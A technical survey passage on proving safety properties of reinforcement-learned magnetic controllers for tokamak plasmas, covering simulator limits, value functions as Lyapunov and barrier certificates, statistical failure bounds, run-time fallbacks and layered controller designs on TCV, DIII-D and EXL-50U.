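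**Heating and transport.** The 2022 set-up represents heating and transport with a few polynomial coefficients, which can't reproduce every real profile, such as the steep pressure drop at the edge of an H-mode plasma. Newer versions of FGE can calculate how the current profile evolves. Heiß and colleagues compared this calculation with RAPTOR, an established code for plasma profiles, in a case where external heating moved the peak of the current away from the centre. The two agreed well, but the pressure and conductivity still came from RAPTOR. This version would give a verifier a more accurate model, but it would add a state for each coefficient of the current profile, and the verifier would still need bounds on the pressure and conductivity profiles.

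The simulator treats the resistance of every conductor as known and constant. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% for each degree of warming, and TCV's coils heat up during a shot. A verifier could easily account for this by giving each resistance a range, since the resistances enter the circuit equation linearly.

The simulator does not model how the power supplies stick when a coil current reverses. A plant model could include this as a switch that keeps the current in coil $i$ at zero until the commanded voltage $|v_i|$ reaches a threshold $V_{\min}$. The prover would need measurements of the threshold and of the longest time a supply can stay stuck. At the highest growth rate, an uncorrected displacement could quadruple if a coil that controls the plasma's height stuck for one millisecond.

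One of the networks learned to avoid sticking, but $|v_i|$ can always exceed $V_{\min}$ when the current is near zero only if, at each moment of the shot, the planned reversal goes in one direction. The network's output is a continuous function of its inputs, so if it commands a positive voltage for some readings with a near-zero current and a negative one for others, it must command zero volts somewhere in between. The closed-loop proof also has to show that no plasma produces the readings in between.

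A proof has to show that the loop never enters the regions that the simulator represents badly. The same model can be used for this proof, because the plasma can only cross into such a region from a state where the model is still accurate. So it is enough to prove that no accurately modelled state leads into one of these regions within one control step. The prover would need an inequality on the state that precisely describes each region, and a margin for the model's error at its edge.

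## Does the large critic have to be verified?

The critic does not have to be verified, because it never runs on TCV. The closed-loop claim involves only the actor, the plant and their inputs. Training affects that claim only through the actor's weights, which stay fixed during a shot. If errors in the critic led to bad weights, a verifier could look for the resulting fault in the actor. Proving the critic accurate would not make the actor safe, because training moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly but doesn't guarantee that the actor chooses them.

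The critic could still help with a proof. It estimates how well the rest of a run will go, and a function of that kind is a natural candidate for a certificate.

### Why the critic has a memory

The critic's inputs, which include the hyperbolic tangent of the last commanded action, enter an LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer of 256 units that carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM's outputs and the original inputs then pass through two layers of 256 ELU neurons, and a final linear layer produces one number, the estimated future reward. The critic has 718,337 parameters, 2.7 times as many as the actor, and can be this large because it does not have to meet the 50-microsecond deadline.

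Degrave and colleagues tested whether the size or the memory matters by training with critics that have no memory:

| Critic | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, 256 units | 718,337 | Best |
| Without memory, 256 units wide | 266,497 | Notably worse |
| Without memory, 512 units wide | 926,209 | Still worse than with memory |
| Without memory, 1,024 units wide | 3,425,281 | Still worse than with memory |

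Almost five times as many parameters did not make up for a critic's lack of memory, because the measurements at one moment do not determine what happens next. Suppose two simulated plasmas give identical readings, but one has a higher resistance. Under the same voltages, its current falls while the other's holds steady, so it earns a future reward of 40 and the other earns 80. A critic without memory must give both the same estimate. If the two cases are equally common, its best estimate is 60, which is wrong by 20 each time, and widening the network does not reduce that error. A critic with memory can tell the plasmas apart by how their currents responded to earlier voltages. It can also account for delayed commands that have not yet affected the readings. In training, the critic with memory learned from sequences of 64 steps, or 6.4 milliseconds.

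The simulator could also give the critic the hidden quantities. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* reports that giving the critic this information led to a higher reward and made training about twice as fast. Hansen, Ögren and Ernst (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, show that when the actor has memory, a critic that depends on the state alone is generally ill-defined, because the actor's later actions also depend on that memory. Adding the memory to the critic's inputs solves this. TCV's actor has no memory, so the simulator's full state, the latest readings and the planned targets should be enough. Such a critic would also be closer to a certificate, which has to be a function of the state.

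### How a value function resembles a Lyapunov function

Let $\ell_k$ be the amount by which the reward at step $k$ falls short of its maximum of 1. For a fixed actor and a plant without noise, the discounted sum of these shortfalls from a state $x_k$ is

$$J(x_k) = \ell_k + \gamma_d\,\ell_{k+1} + \gamma_d^2\,\ell_{k+2} + \dots = \ell_k + \gamma_d\, J(x_{k+1}).$$

This is the value function, written as a cost. Like a Lyapunov function, it is small when the plasma is on target and will stay there, and large when trouble lies ahead. To be a certificate, it must also decrease at every step. Rearranging the equation gives the change:

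$$J(x_{k+1}) - J(x_k) = \frac{(1-\gamma_d)\,J(x_k) - \ell_k}{\gamma_d}.$$

So $J$ decreases only if $\ell_k > (1-\gamma_d)\,J(x_k)$, which means the present cost must exceed a weighted average of the present and future costs.

For example, when the plasma swings through its target height, the cost is close to zero but will rise as the plasma overshoots. $J$ therefore increases, even if the controller is about to bring the plasma to rest. Without discounting ($\gamma_d = 1$), $J$ could never increase.

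### What a discount of 0.99 hides

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a time scale of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ steps, which is 10 milliseconds at 10 kHz. An error 10 milliseconds ahead counts for 37% of its full weight, and one 100 milliseconds ahead for 0.004%. If a coil current will drift to its limit in half a second, that failure has a weight of about $10^{-22}$, so it would hardly affect the value function.

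*Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for linear plants with quadratic costs, the optimal value function is a Lyapunov function for a modified loop in which every step is multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma_d}$. For TCV's discount this factor is 0.995, so a displacement in the real loop could grow by 0.5% per step while the modified loop remained stable. At 10 kHz, that displacement would double every 14 milliseconds.

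An optimal controller can behave this way. Suppose a displacement follows $x_{k+1} = 1.005\,x_k + u_k$, so it grows at about 50 per second without control. Suppose also that the penalty on the command needed to hold it still is twice the penalty on the displacement. With a discount of 0.99, the optimal controller lets the displacement grow by 0.15% per step, which multiplies it by more than three million in one second. In this model, the problem disappears for growth rates above about 100 per second, because the future penalty then rises faster than the discount reduces it. The main concern is therefore slow drifts rather than the strongly elongated plasmas of 2022, which had growth rates of 150 and 1,400 per second.

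For linear plants, de Brusse and colleagues prove that adding a suitable quadratic term turns the value function into a Lyapunov function whenever the loop is stable.

### Other ways the TCV critic falls short

The critic estimates an average over measurement noise, plasma properties and the random actions used in training. A certificate has to decrease for every plasma and all allowed noise when the actor takes its mean action. Even if $J$ decreases on average, it can increase for the plasma being controlled.

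The estimate would also have to be very accurate. With costs between 0 and 1, $J$ lies between 0 and 100, but it changes by at most about 1 per step unless the run ends early. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.5 at each of two successive states, the errors can cancel even the largest possible decrease. A longer time scale makes this worse. With a discount of 0.9999, which corresponds to one second, $J$ could be as high as 10,000, but the largest change per step would still be about 1.

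Moving targets cause $J$ to increase even when nothing is wrong, because a plasma that was exactly on target develops a tracking error once the target starts to move. A certificate must therefore depend on time as well as on the state. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (2022) extends the theory of discounted costs to this case.

The reward also barely depends on some directions of the state, so $J$ may hardly change if the coil currents drift while the plasma stays the same. A Lyapunov function has to increase in every direction away from the target, or the proof cannot bound the currents.

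Finally, the critic takes a history of measurements and an action as inputs, but the certificate needs a state. The verifier can substitute the actor's own command for the action, but the history is harder to handle. Treating the LSTM's memory as part of the state would add 512 numbers to a plant with about 100 currents, and the verifier would also have to bound the LSTM's internal products at every step.

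### Certificates that start from value functions

Researchers have tried to repair value functions for use as certificates. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, start from a finished policy and its learned value function, add a small neural network as a correction, and relax the decrease condition. The function $V$ may increase for a while, as long as a weighted average over the next $M$ steps is lower than its present value:

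$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma_i(x_k)\, V(x_{k+i}) < V(x_k), \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x_k) \ge 1.$$

This would allow the plasma to overshoot, but a verifier would have to follow the loop for $M$ steps instead of one. Long and colleagues used 15 steps for a pendulum and 20 for a cart-pole. Their learned functions met the condition at every state they sampled, including a million for the cart-pole, or about 32 samples along each of its four dimensions. With 100 state variables, even two samples per dimension would require about $10^{30}$ samples.

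They did obtain formal proofs with alpha-beta-CROWN, but only for controllers that they trained together with their certificates. Allowing two or three steps instead of one enlarged the proved region from 43 to 90 units of volume for the pendulum, but only from 103 to 114 for a planar quadrotor. They write that verifying a reinforcement-learned policy together with a learned certificate and learned weights is still too hard for existing tools.

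*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) changes the reward instead. It starts with a known Lyapunov function for some controller and makes the cost at each step at least proportional to that function. The cost then exceeds $(1-\gamma_d)J$ by a fixed fraction of the optimal value function $J$, so $J$ is itself a Lyapunov function. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the controller receives the full state. Using this method on TCV would also require an initial Lyapunov function, perhaps one for a conventional controller near a single equilibrium.

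A value function can also serve as a barrier function. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, use a reward of 1 for every safe step and end the run at the first unsafe one. With a discount of 0.99, a state that can stay safe forever has an optimal value of 100, and a state that must fail within $H$ steps has at most $100\,(1-0.99^H)$. A threshold between the two separates safe states from doomed ones, provided that the learned value is wrong by less than $50 \times 0.99^H$:

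| Longest time to an unavoidable failure | Steps at 10 kHz | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | 45 |
| 10 ms | 100 | 18 |
| 50 ms | 500 | 0.33 |
| 100 ms | 1,000 | 0.002 |

The method therefore suits systems that fail quickly. In the simple model of the vertical instability with limited voltage, failure can take arbitrarily long, because a plasma just beyond the recoverable distance drifts away very slowly at first. At a growth rate of 150 per second, a plasma 0.1% beyond that distance takes 46 milliseconds to reach twice that distance. The result also shows only that some safe command exists, so a verifier would still have to check the command that the actor chooses.

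The cart-pole experiments by Tan and colleagues show that good control is weak evidence of a valid certificate. A standard value network led to an average score of 493 out of 500, yet it met the barrier conditions at only 48% of sampled states. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values raised that share to 75%.

*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) keeps the critic running during control and adjusts its 101 parameters so that the critic's value keeps decreasing. This is the only case here in which the critic would have to be verified, because it is part of the controller. All 600 simulated starts succeeded with a control period of 2 milliseconds. A variant with a 4-millisecond period failed the decrease check on one of 300 new starts, although the pole still settled.

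These studies differ sharply in how much they prove:

| Work | Systems | Formally proved | Sampled or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, finished policies | Pendulum (2 states), cart-pole (4) | Nothing for the learned policies | 10,000 and 1,000,000 states |
| Long and colleagues, joint training | Pendulum, path tracking, planar quadrotor (6) | Stability from a region around the target | The size of that region |
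| Olkin and colleagues | Double integrator (2), cart-pole (4), humanoid robot | A theorem for the exact optimum | Numerical solutions and walking trials |
| Tan and colleagues | Cart-pole (4) | A theorem for sufficiently accurate values | The learned function |
| Osinenko | Cart-pole (4) | Stability within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of the target | 600 starts |

None of them formally proves a certificate for a finished reinforcement-learned policy like the TCV actor.

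### What a certificate for TCV would need

The TCV team could train a new value function for the finished actor without changing the actor. The simulator would supply the full state, including the vessel currents and the hidden plasma properties, so the value function would not depend on measurement history. The team could also make it more sensitive to slow drifts by penalising coil currents that stray from their planned values and using a discount closer to 1. The new value function would still be only a candidate that needs to be verified.

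The candidate would then need further training on the decrease condition, using the worst-case plasma and noise at each state instead of the average. Like the networks of Wei and colleagues, it should be smooth and have known bounds on its slope and curvature, so that a branch-and-bound verifier can check large boxes of states at once. The certificate would have to cover about 100 state variables, and the decrease condition would include the actor and a plasma model with proved error bounds.

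## Which guarantees are within reach now?

Nobody can yet prove the full closed-loop claim for the TCV actor, but existing methods could support four narrower guarantees. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they concern the network's commands, the loop's stability near one operating point, the failure rate in simulation, and a conventional controller's ability to take over in time.

### Limits on the commands

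Anyone with the weights could use an open-loop verifier to compute a guaranteed range for each of the 19 voltages over a chosen set of measurements. A set that allows every conceivable reading gives valid but very wide ranges. A more useful set starts from the readings of a past TCV shot and adds a margin for noise at each control step. One second of control then requires 10,000 checks. If each check took ten seconds on one processor core, 64 cores would finish in under half an hour.

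The most basic guarantee is that every voltage stays within its supply's range. The same ranges show how far noise alone can move a command. If noise can swing the in-vessel circuit from one voltage limit to the other, the network is too sensitive at that point in the shot. With a linear map from plasma to readings, engineers could also check that the in-vessel circuit pushes the plasma back down when it sits 1 cm too high. A failed check would not prove a fault, because the network may use other coils for part of the correction.

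The controller's response to broken sensors is worth checking too. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) had to do without 33 of 114 magnetic sensors on the American tokamak DIII-D. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, they point out that earlier learned controllers, including TCV's, assume that every sensor works. A verifier could compute how much each voltage changes when one of TCV's 72 flux and field sensors reads zero. Checking pairs of failures would add 2,556 cases at each step.

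None of these checks covers the plasma's response, so a network could satisfy them all and still lose the plasma.

### Stability near one operating point

The eigenvalue test that engineers use for conventional controllers also works for the learned actor. Its layers are all smooth enough to have a slope at every input. Near a given set of readings, the actor therefore behaves like a matrix $K$ with 19 rows and 92 columns, which turns a small change in the readings into a small change in the voltages. Leaving out delays, the loop becomes

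$$\delta x_{k+1} = (A_d + B_d K C)\,\delta x_k,$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ describe the linearized plant over one 0.1-millisecond step. If every eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets has an absolute value below 1, small deviations die out. A classical theorem by Lyapunov extends this to the nonlinear loop, provided that the state starts close enough to the operating point.

The matrix has about 138 rows, one for each of roughly 100 currents and 38 stored voltage commands that represent a delay, so a laptop can find its eigenvalues in a fraction of a second. Engineers could repeat the test for 1,000 combinations of plasma properties at 100 moments of the shot. At 20 milliseconds per test, computing the eigenvalues would take about half an hour, plus the time to produce the linear models. Engineers could also compute how much extra gain and delay the loop can tolerate.

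An ohmic circuit drives the plasma current by steadily changing its own current, so the coil currents keep changing even when the plasma is steady. Engineers would have to linearize around a slowly drifting trajectory and treat it as frozen during each test. Stability at each frozen moment does not strictly imply stability along the whole trajectory.

The eigenvalues also give no indication of how far a deviation grows before it dies out. Take the matrix

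$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every deviation eventually decays to zero. But if the state starts at $(0, 1)$, its first component grows from 0 to 3.9 in nine steps. On TCV, a transient like this could carry the plasma out of the region where the linear model holds.

To find a region that the loop never leaves, one can look for a quadratic Lyapunov function, $V = \delta x^{T} P\,\delta x$. Quadratic-constraint methods describe each neuron by an inequality. If a neuron's output $v$ always lies between $a z$ and $b z$ for inputs $z$ in some range, then

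$$(v - a z)(b z - v) \ge 0.$$

A solver then searches for a matrix $P$ and one weight per neuron that together guarantee $V$ decreases. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of matrix optimization problem for which reliable solvers exist.

For TCV, the matrix $P$ has 9,591 unknown entries, and the 1,024 neurons add one unknown weight each. A standard solver would need about 0.9 gigabytes for its main matrix, which is manageable. Tighter constraints that link every pair of neurons would add more than half a million unknowns and raise the memory needed to over two terabytes. The version without these constraints may be too loose to succeed, and LayerNorm does not fit it because LayerNorm acts on 256 numbers at once.

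Published results also cover much smaller networks. A standard solver found no certificate for the neural observers of Wang, Liu and colleagues at only 128 neurons.

Taking $P$ from the linear model needs less computation, because it only requires solving linear equations. A network verifier then checks whether $V$ still decreases when the true actor replaces $K$. The result is useful only if the proved region is wider than the deviations that measurement noise causes. Even then, the result covers one shape with fixed targets, and only as far as the linearized plasma model is valid.

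### A bound on the failure rate in simulation

Simulation can cover the whole shot, including moving targets and the nonlinear plasma. Engineers would draw plasma properties and noise at random as in training, run the deployed actor, and count a run as a failure if the plasma state ever leaves the safe set. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.001$, this chance drops below 5% at $N = 2{,}995$. So if 3,000 runs all succeed, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This calculation requires no knowledge of the network or the plasma equations.

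Tracey and colleagues give the best available figure for computing time. During training, FGE took around two seconds for a typical control step on one processor core, or roughly five hours for 10,000 steps.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without failure | Core-hours | Time on 5,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,500 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150,000 | 30 hours |
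| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 15 million | 125 days |

The 2022 team ran 5,000 simulators in parallel for a day or more, so a 1-in-1,000 guarantee is well within reach. Simulation times estimated from training are probably too high, because training adds random changes to the actions, which gives FGE's solver poorer starting guesses and pushes the plasma towards states that barely exist. The deployed actor does neither. One evaluation takes about two minutes in the DIII-D simulator that Sorokin and colleagues used, so 3,000 would take only about 100 core-hours, though each run is probably a tenth as long as the TCV runs, at 1,000 control steps.

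On the real machine, 3,000 shots with 15 minutes between them would take a month of continuous operation.

The same runs can also bound the shape error. Suppose engineers record the largest shape error in each of the 2,995 runs, and the worst of these is 1.8 cm. Then, with 95% confidence, a new simulated run has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 1.8 cm.

The test is valid only if the team fixes the number of runs in advance and uses fresh runs after any retraining. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 5% chance of passing, so if a team tries 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% reduces this risk and takes only 6,905 runs instead of 2,995.

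A low average failure rate can also hide a type of plasma on which the network always fails. Suppose the network fails whenever resistance, pressure and central safety factor all lie in the lowest tenth of their ranges. With independent draws, this happens in 1 run in 1,000, so the network still has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. An experimenter with this type of plasma would lose it every time. Running a separate batch of 3,000 in each corner of the parameter box would expose the fault, but it would take eight times as many runs.

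The simulated distribution may also differ from the real one. If real plasmas all came from one tenth of the simulated distribution, their failure rate could be up to ten times the average, or 1 in 100. That calculation still assumes that the simulator itself is right. For three controllers that held a steady, simple plasma, Tracey and colleagues measured these shape errors:

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
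|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated version | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated version with a stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The error on the machine was 1.8 to 4.8 times the simulated error, and the controller with the best simulated result had the largest ratio. A statistical bound of 2 cm in simulation might therefore not hold on TCV.

### A monitor with a conventional fallback

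A run-time monitor can check the plasma at every control step and hand control to a conventional controller if a limit is crossed. The proof then has to cover the monitor, the switch and the conventional controller, but not the network, however complicated it is. Degrave and colleagues recommend such a fallback.

The hard part is timing. In the simple model of the vertical instability, the monitor must act before the displacement reaches $L$, the most that full voltage can still correct. Suppose the conventional controller's voltage takes effect a time $\tau$ after the displacement crosses a threshold $z_0$, and that until then the network pushes the plasma the wrong way at full voltage. The displacement becomes

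$$z(\tau) = z_0\,e^{\gamma\tau} + L\,(e^{\gamma\tau} - 1).$$

It stays below $L$ only if $z_0 < (2e^{-\gamma\tau} - 1)\,L$. The table gives the highest safe threshold as a share of $L$:

| Time to take over | Growth rate 150 per second | Growth rate 1,400 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 97% | 74% |
| 0.3 ms | 91% | 31% |
| 0.5 ms | 86% | Too late |
| 1 ms | 72% | Too late |
| 4 ms | 10% | Too late |

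For the basic demonstration, a monitor has a few milliseconds to act, which is plenty. For the most elongated plasma, it has less than half a millisecond to measure, decide, switch and wait for the power supplies to respond. A proof could assume less harmful commands from the network, for example by using the verified command ranges, but the threshold would then depend on the network again.

Besides checking the plasma's height, a monitor could check whether the plasma still resembles those in training. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), who developed a learned controller for DIII-D, propose this for power plants. They would treat any plasma outside the trained range as a failure and activate machine protection. The monitor would need an equilibrium reconstruction to estimate plasma properties that are not measured directly, and their paper reports that each calculation takes 1 to 2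 milliseconds. That is fast enough to follow slow changes in pressure, but too slow to catch a vertical drift in a strongly elongated plasma.

False alarms also matter, because a monitor that triggers wrongly once in 100,000 checks would interrupt almost 10% of one-second shots. The interruption can itself be dangerous. In a TCV experiment by Wang and colleagues, the controller began a planned early shutdown and was reducing the plasma current smoothly. TCV's disruption detector misclassified the rapid change as an uncontrolled event and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. A proof therefore has to show that the fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor might trigger, including states where nothing is wrong.

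Switching between controllers at scheduled times is routine. TCV switches from a traditional controller to the network in every shot that uses it. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes more than ten shots on this Chinese tokamak in which engineers switched to a learned controller and back. In one of them, the plasma moved a long way vertically after the standard system took over again. Emergency switches would start from worse conditions than scheduled ones.

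A fallback also needs a conventional controller that can hold the same plasma. Nobody has built one for TCV's two droplets. Degrave and colleagues think existing approaches could probably stabilise the droplets, but only with a lot of design work. In droplet shots, a fallback could at best shut the plasma down.

### Are newer controllers easier to verify?

Since 2022, researchers have changed the network's inputs, its size and its share of the control task. Each change affects what a proof must cover.

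The 2023 TCV upgrade added a memory outside the network. The original actor could leave a steady error in the plasma current, because it had no record of past errors. Tracey and colleagues therefore gave it the average current error since the start of control, which the control system updates at every step:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{e_t - m_{t-1}}{t}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error and $m_t$ is the new average. A verifier would have to track the average as one more state, whose update rule changes with time. But the average can never exceed the largest single error, whereas the integral in a PID controller can grow without limit.

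An average of the error gives a weaker guarantee than a true integral. If the current stays 1 kA too low, an integral keeps growing, so the controller pushes harder until the error disappears. An average settles at 1 kA, so the error can persist. With a true integral, engineers could prove that any steady state has zero error, whereas the average would require them to prove a bound on the error for the particular network. In simulations of a steady plasma, adding the average as an input reduced the current error considerably and made the shape error slightly larger.

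As part of the upgrade, Tracey and colleagues also cut the training time for the basic demonstration from 40 hours to about 10 by starting some simulators in the middle of the shot. This helps verification indirectly, because a team would have time to retrain the actor several times to make it easier to verify.

The network that Subbotin and colleagues trained for DIII-D is far simpler than TCV's. It has 132 inputs, one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and 18 outputs, for a total of about 38,700 parameters, a seventh as many as the TCV actor. Because it uses ReLU and has no LayerNorm, a verifier can in principle compute exact bounds on its outputs. It runs at 4 kHz, so a proof for one second of control covers 4,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for TCV's controller.

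The plant is more complicated, however. The network's outputs control choppers, which switch a supply on and off to produce an average voltage, instead of setting voltages directly. Their response depends nonlinearly on the command, the coil current and the supply voltage. Several coils also share a return connection that stores charge, so the proof needs additional states. The wiring between coils and supplies can change between shots, and each network and its proof are valid for only one wiring. The simulator also follows the plasma's temperatures, which FGE did not do in 2022.

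The team trained the network to issue one command per millisecond but ran it at four per millisecond. Sorokin and colleagues did the same and saw no loss of quality. Even so, a proof that assumes the training rate would not cover the controller as it runs on the machine.

DIII-D normally runs a separate 20 kHz controller for the vertical position, and the control system adds its commands to the network's. In one shot the team switched it off after three seconds, and control quality did not change. A proof has to cover both controllers acting together unless the fast one is off, in which case the network alone must keep the plasma stable. The better of the team's controllers held the shape to within 1.5 cm and the plasma's centre to within 1 cm, but the vertical error of the X-point was about 4 cm.

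The 2026 version by Sorokin and colleagues is more flexible and harder to verify. One network handles many shapes, which the operator describes with 11 numbers, and it tolerates missing sensors. During training, each magnetic sensor had a 30% chance of being switched off at the start of every run. With 114 sensors, there are $2^{114}$ combinations of failures, or about $2 \times 10^{34}$. A proof for one shot has to cover only one combination, because the engineers inspect the sensors beforehand and keep the same list throughout the shot. The inputs from missing sensors become constants, which leaves the verifier with 81 magnetic readings.

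On the machine, this network's average shape errors were 2.6 to 3.4 cm. In a second simulator, its errors were 3.4 to 4.5 cm, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 cm for DIII-D's classical shape controller on the same tasks. Sorokin and colleagues note that engineers had tuned the classical controller for that operating point, and that it lacks the network's tolerance for missing sensors.

The network also has an extra output trained to predict its own shape error. On past DIII-D shots, this prediction differed from a full reconstruction by 1.2 to 1.4 cm on average. A monitor could compare the two estimates and hand over control if they differ by too much.

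The EXL-50U controller by Xing and colleagues has as many neurons as the TCV actor, in four hidden layers of 256, but it is much easier to verify. Its only input is the plasma's height, and its only output is a voltage between −180 and 180 V. A verifier can therefore bound the output as tightly as necessary by splitting the input range into small intervals, which is impossible for the TCV actor because it has 92 inputs.

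The plant has 386 states but is linear. If the network's curve of voltage against plasma height lies between two straight lines through the origin, the circle criterion, a classical result, can establish stability through a test of the plant's frequency response. That test remains practical with hundreds of states. The network probably does not command exactly zero volts at zero height, so the proof would show only that the plasma settles near its target. The plant model also changes every 10 milliseconds as the plasma evolves, which the basic criterion does not allow for.

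The plant model is less certain than its simple form suggests. To reproduce two real shots under conventional control, Xing and colleagues had to multiply the modelled height signal by 2.6 for one and 2.3 for the other, and add noise. Without these corrections, the simulated plasma in the second shot tended to run out of control, although the real one stayed within bounds. A proof would have to allow for an uncertain scale factor of this size.

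In seven shots, Xing and colleagues compared 100 milliseconds of conventional control with the next 100 milliseconds under the network. Average height errors were typically 1 to 5 mm for both, and the network used less voltage in every shot. In one shot they kept the network in control while the plasma current fell, and the oscillations grew. They attribute this to the growing difference between the plasma and the model used for training.

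In 2026, Wang and colleagues reported tests on TCV of a layered design in which the neural network never commands a voltage. The network uses the desired shape and estimates of the plasma's internal properties to propose currents for the shaping coils, and conventional controllers then produce those currents. A 10 kHz controller also holds the vertical position and the plasma current, while a 1 kHz loop controls the radial position.

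The network's attention block, a component that has been hard for open-loop verifiers to handle, processes only the desired shape. If the experimenters fix the shape in advance, the block's output is a known constant at each moment. The uncertain inputs are then the plasma current, the normalised pressure, the central safety factor and the toroidal field. Splitting four input ranges is practical, so a verifier should be able to prove tight limits on the proposed currents.

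A proof of vertical stability can leave out the network. Engineers would limit the network's proposed currents and how fast they may change, then treat them as a disturbance to a conventional loop. Suppose the loop reduces a displacement to 0.70 of its size at each step, and changes in the proposed currents push the plasma by at most 0.03 mm per step. The resulting displacement never exceeds $0.03/0.30 = 0.1$ mm, whatever the network computes. Wang and colleagues also recommend limiting the rate of change, because the network and the radial position controller can otherwise work against each other.

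Accuracy is harder to prove. On a test set, the proposed currents differed from the conventional solver's by a median of 18 A per coil, and by no more than 105 A in 99% of cases, but errors measured on samples don't establish a bound for every case. The design also has no direct feedback on the shape error, so it only partly corrects errors in the plan, through the estimated plasma properties.

With a diverted plasma and changing heating power, the overall shape error on TCV was about 7 mm, most of it systematic. The radial position, which has its own feedback, was off by about 1 mm. While the plasma changed from limited to diverted, the measured error rose to about 2.5 cm, partly because the error calculation compared the plasma with the next target shape. In a separate test with two X-points at unequal positions, the design balanced them better than TCV's standard control but worse than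 a conventional controller with direct shape feedback.

| Controller | Network's task | What a stability proof has to include | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022 | 19 voltages from 92 measurements | Network and full plasma model | 0.75 cm shape error in the basic demonstration |
| TCV, 2023 | The same, with an average current error as an option | The same, plus one changing state | 0.70 cm with a steady plasma |
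| DIII-D, 2025 | 18 power-supply commands | Small network, choppers and plasma, with or without a fast vertical controller | Within 1.5 cm |
| DIII-D, 2026 | The same, for many shapes and missing sensors | The same, for the chosen shapes and sensors | 2.6 to 3.4 cm |
| EXL-50U, 2026 | One voltage from the plasma's height | A curve and a linear plant | 1 to 5 mm in height |
| TCV, 2026 | Proposed coil currents | Conventional controllers, linear plasma model and limits on the proposals | About 7 mm |

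The measured results come from different machines, plasmas and definitions of error, so they do not rank the controllers.

### One network or several layers

The main argument for a single network is that it takes less design effort. Degrave and colleagues specify what the plasma should do, and the network learns how to do it in training. They don't need a separate reconstruction or several coordinated loops. Wang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning is the more general approach, since a better physics model requires no change to the algorithm. A single network can also use every coil for every purpose and learn to work without certain sensors.

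Proofs about a single network have the advantage of covering the loop that actually runs, whereas a layered proof depends on assumptions about every connection between the parts. TCV's disruption during the planned shutdown arose at such a connection, even though the magnetic controller was working as intended. The layered design also relies on a real-time reconstruction, which contains its own equilibrium solver. A stability proof can avoid analyzing that solver by allowing for any estimate within fixed limits, but an accuracy proof cannot.

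Wang and colleagues argue for a layered design, in which conventional controllers stand between the network and the hardware, because engineers can add protective limits at that layer and the network takes little computation to train. Training involves no simulation over time and took about six hours on one graphics processor, and in simulation a single network handled a wide range of plasma shapes. If solvers become fast enough, they could replace the network, which Wang and colleagues consider attractive for power plants.

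The layered design is the better choice for anyone who needs a proof soon, because it reduces the most urgent claim, vertical stability, to a problem that control engineers already know how to handle. It has this advantage only for plasmas that a conventional controller can hold. The two droplets of 2022 had no conventional controller underneath, and the network that commands every coil itself is the only controller that has held them for a full control window on TCV.
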